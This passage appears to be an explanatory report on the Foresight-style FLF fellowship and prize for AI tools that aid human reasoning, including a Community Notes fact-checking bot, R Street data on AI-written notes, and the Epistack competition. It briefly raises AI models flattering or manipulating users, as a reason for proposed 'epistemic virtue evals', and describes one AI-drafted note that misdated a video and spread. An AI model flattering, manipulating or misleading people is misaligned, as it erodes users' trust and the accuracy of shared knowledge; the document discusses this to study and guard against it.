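The first step is the easiest to accept, and it doesn't depend on how fast AI advances. The second is harder to accept, because two AI companies may both know that racing is dangerous and still race because neither trusts the other to stop. Better information would not change that, but tools for making agreements and checking that people keep them might. FLF's case therefore depends on those tools as well as on tools for finding the truth.

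### Epistemics and coordination

FLF divides the field into epistemics (finding out what is true and whom to trust) and coordination (agreeing and acting together).

The research organization Forethought has described both halves in some detail. Its *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) covers 19 possible tools and thanks Aguirre and Ben Goldhaber, among others, for their input.

Reliability tracking is an example from epistemics. A reader who came across a claim by a politician or company could instantly see how reliable that source's past statements on the topic had been, and would get a warning if the record was bad. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), an earlier article in the series, describes another tool, which highlights sentences that are persuasive but misleading or that misrepresent the work they cite.

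Automated negotiation is one example of a coordination tool. Each side would give its private information to a neutral AI system that both trust, and the system would look for a deal that suits both. For instance, it could take the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would accept, and suggest a price in between without revealing either figure. Forethought also imagines monitoring systems that confirm whether rivals are keeping an agreement without exposing their secrets, and these come closest to solving the racing problem.

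Tools that help any group cooperate would also help a cartel. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar discussed this danger in Forethought's *AI for civilizational sanity* in April 2026. The people harmed by a secret deal have good reason to block it, but they can do so only if they find out in time. So it matters a great deal who gets these tools first.

### Would AI companies build these tools anyway?

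The third step of FLF's argument is the most doubtful, because companies already offer tools that look up claims and summarize evidence. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* reports an estimate that users of X asked the chatbots Grok and Perplexity to check facts almost 1.4 million times between March and September 2025. Some of those requests were jokes, but plenty of people clearly want automated fact-checking when they can ask for it in one line.

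AI forecasting has also improved quickly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared the ten best AI forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters on Metaculus, the website that Aguirre helped start. In the second quarter of 2025, just before the fellowship, the team of bots trailed the professionals by about 20 points on the contest's scale. By summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, far too small to be statistically significant, although four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. This supports FLF's claim that AI can supply good tools. It also suggests that some will be developed without much help from a charity, since better general-purpose models probably account for much of the gain.

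FLF has a reasonable answer. In *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs* (2026), the call for entries to its prize competition, FLF argued that existing research assistants mostly produce material for one person, which others can't easily combine, build on or defend against hostile critics. A company earns money from an assistant that its customers like, but it has much less reason to maintain a shared record of evidence that its competitors could use, or to publish tests showing that its own model flatters people. FLF's money will probably do the most good if it is spent on such shared records and independent tests.

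Other funders have now entered the field. In November 2026, a Cornell team won a multiyear $10 million award from the Laude Institute to build tools for public discussion and for independent tests of the AI systems that take part in it, according to *Cornell team wins $10M to build tools for trust and public debate* (2026). The award is about 50 times the prize pool for FLF's competition, so FLF can no longer assume that gaps in this field will remain unfilled.

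### How the fellowship worked

FLF gave candidates about three weeks to apply, until 9 June 2025. FLF's *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*, the job listing, was open to people anywhere in the world and described a full-time contract that mixed remote and office work. Fellows received:

- a stipend of $25,000 to $50,000 for the 12 weeks
- a place in a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area
- discussion and guidance from experts in related fields
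- an invitation to present their work at the end to possible funders, including FLF

FLF called the format "somewhere between a research fellowship and a startup incubator" and expected fellows to produce plans and prototypes. It said that in some cases it would be glad to continue its support afterwards or help launch a new organization.

The fellowship let FLF watch people work for 12 weeks before deciding whether to back them with larger sums. This cost less than recruiting a founder and paying for a whole organization. But while 12 weeks is long enough to show that a tool works, it is too short to show that the tool improves anyone's decisions.

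FLF reportedly took on 30 fellows. If so, the stipends cost between $750,000 and $1.5 million, or 3% to 6% of FLF's founding grant. The office, the experts and FLF's staff time would add to this.

The reported projects include deliberation markets, negotiation aids, and a survey of more than 1,000 Americans conducted with Polis, software that groups people by how they vote on one another's statements. Outsiders can assess Nathan Young's fact-checking bot more easily than the others because X publishes its data on fact-checks and how people rate them.

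### A bot that writes fact-checks

X has a fact-checking feature called Community Notes. Users write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other users rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. In July 2025 X began letting AI systems write notes too, but only humans can rate them.

Nathan Young, in *World's First AI Community Note*, explains how the bot worked at that stage:

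1. Users ask for a note on a post. If enough of them do, X may pass the post to the bot.
2. The bot sends the post to Perplexity, which searches the web and returns a summary with citations.
3. A second AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, reads the post and the research, decides whether a note is needed and drafts one of fewer than 280 characters.
4. Claude opens the web page that the draft links to and checks that it supports the note. AI models often invent links, so the bot rejects any draft that fails this check.
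5. Claude filters the remaining drafts. It drops a draft if the post was sarcastic or rhetorical, if the correction is minor, or if the note only claims that something did not happen.
6. The bot submits the surviving notes to X, where human raters decide their fate.

Young added the rule about things that did not happen because the bot tended to deny events after seeing only a small sample of the evidence. In the bot's instructions, Young gives the example of a rumour that Donald Trump had died. The note should cite and link to a Reuters report that Trump was seen golfing on 29 August 2025, rather than declare the rumour false. Readers can then draw their own conclusion, and the note stays true whatever happens later.

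Young's notes got more than 700,000 views in three weeks, though views don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. At the time, Young called the bot "mediocre", and X limited how often it could post.

According to Young, the bot wrote the first AI note on Community Notes that human raters approved for display, and a lead engineer at X publicly credited it with this. The title of Young's article is broader, but people had long used software to check facts, and other AI accounts were also joining Community Notes. Young doubted that the work would have happened without funding from FLF and, separately, from Jaan Tallinn, so FLF can claim part of the credit.

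### How AI notes compare with human ones

The think tank R Street later studied X's public data for September 2025 through March 2026. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes in that time, 7.4% of the total. The table compares these notes with notes by humans.

| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all notes that X displayed | 18.0% | 8.9% |
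| Share rated helpful, among notes that received a final verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Notes with at least one source link | 100% | 87.8% |
| Ratings needed for each displayed note | 304 | 908 |
| Median time from writing to verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |

These are strong results for AI writers in general, but they don't show how well Young's bot did, because X has not revealed who runs the accounts. Two of the AI accounts did worse than the average human. The second row leaves out notes that X held back because only one political side supported them, so it makes both groups look better than a full count would.

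The figures measure whether raters found a note helpful, which is related to accuracy but not the same. AI writers may also choose easier posts to correct. Still, their advantage held in every main topic R Street examined, including politics, where X displayed 15.8% of AI notes and 5.7% of human ones.

Young had expected AI to get notes to readers much faster, but the time to a verdict was almost the same for both groups, presumably because both wait for the same human raters. An AI writer could still save time by drafting its note sooner after a post appears, which this measure does not capture.

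AI accounts quickly became major contributors to X's Community Notes. By November 2025, the most prolific contributor was an AI account that had submitted 1,143 notes since 1 September, 174 of which raters found helpful (Mantzarlis, 2025, *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*). In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all the notes on display, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. Keith Coleman, the X executive in charge of the product, replied that people "clearly value notes from AI writers".

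### Can people trust a biased model?

The growth of AI notes is relevant to one of the main objections to FLF's programme, that people will not trust tools built on AI models that may be subtly biased. A reader raised this objection in early 2026 in the comments on Forethought's newsletter. The reader worried that half of the public would think a model leaned left and the other half that it leaned right, even if it were perfectly fair, and suggested building a separate model with fully public training data.

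Someone involved in the fellowship replied that developers would partly find out as they went along and could fix problems by updating the models or changing their instructions, though mistrust might still hold some tools back. The same person recommended "epistemic virtue evals", which test whether an AI system reasons honestly and avoids flattery and manipulation. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp*, a post signed "Ben" that Oly Sourbut of FLF commented on, proposes such tests together with a shared body of knowledge for AI systems to reason from.

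The tests would help experts more than the public. A voter who distrusts an AI company is unlikely to trust its model's test score. Community Notes has a better solution. The model proposes a note, and people with different politics decide whether others see it, so nobody has to trust the model.

Human rating doesn't remove every bias. The owners of a few bots now decide which posts and languages get the most attention, and raters can only vote on the notes they are shown. A draft can also do harm before the vote is over, and more drafts from AI writers mean more chances for this to happen. One proposed note wrongly dated an MSNBC video of a Boston protest to 2017. X never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*.

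### FLF's work in 2026

Several fellowship projects were continuing in early 2026, some with FLF's support, according to the same exchange on Forethought's newsletter. FLF was considering more fellowships but had not decided. Young hoped to raise money for an organization that would improve the bot and bring the Community Notes method to other social networks. It is unclear whether the bot project or any other fellowship project has become an organization.

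Meanwhile FLF had developed a more specific plan. *A Full Epistemic Stack*, a December 2025 post, describes a set of linked tools for building and checking shared knowledge. On 4 June 2026 Sourbut and Jacobson launched a competition for good methods of building such tools, with about $200,000 in prizes.

FLF asked entrants to use AI to turn a mass of evidence into something that other people could search, check and extend. It split the work into three layers:

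- **Ingestion:** collecting messy sources and putting them into a usable form.
- **Structure:** recording which claims support or contradict each other.
- **Assessment:** deciding what to believe, or what to investigate next.

FLF chose three very different test cases. The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute. In 2024 two people debated it for 15 hours before expert judges, who ruled that the virus came from animals, but six statistical analyses of the same evidence gave answers that differed by up to 23 orders of magnitude. Whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole is settled, but the answer rests on a lot of physics that few people can follow. Whether eggs are healthy is an ordinary question that must be made more precise before anyone can answer it. FLF also planned to judge entries on other cases, so a method that suited only these three would not do well.

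On 1 October FLF announced awards totaling more than $200,000 and said it was "still investing in this space". It had estimated a 75% chance that any winner of a $50,000 prize would also get an offer of further paid work. Goldhaber had left FLF by the time of the competition.

### Keeping people in practice

Another objection is that people who let AI weigh evidence for them will get worse at it and then fail to notice when the AI is wrong. Sourbut discussed this loss of skill, along with demand and trust, on the *Future of Life Institute Podcast*.

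Bruce Lewis (2026), one of the competition's winners, shows how a tool can limit the problem. *$5,000 and other good things I got from FLF's Epistack contest* describes HowTruthful, a website that shows a single statement with arguments for and against it. Users rate each argument from 1 to 5 and can open it to see the arguments behind it. Lewis had refused to add AI because he thought people should make the final judgement about what is true. FLF's three layers led him to a compromise in which AI, under supervision, breaks an essay or a video into separate claims and links them, but only humans give the ratings.

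This keeps people in practice at judging arguments but gives them less practice at finding them. An AI system can also influence the result before anyone gives a rating, by leaving out a good argument or wording it badly. Users would need to go back to the original sources from time to time, and Lewis's tool makes this easier by linking each claim from a video to the moment the speaker made it.

Tools like this require much more effort from their users than chatbots do, so demand is a bigger problem for them. Lewis had sometimes wondered whether anyone outside "a handful of other weird people" cared about the idea, and found the prize reassuring. About 200 people joined the competition's online forum, and some stayed after the competition ended. The judges disagreed about HowTruthful's very plain design and wanted the tool to work better for groups.

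FLF expects organizations like itself to be among the first users of the tools. It hopes to use them to set its own priorities, and suggested that good entries could influence millions of dollars of spending a year. Such organizations are a more realistic market than the general public, since a charity deciding where to put that much money has good reason to work through a long argument.
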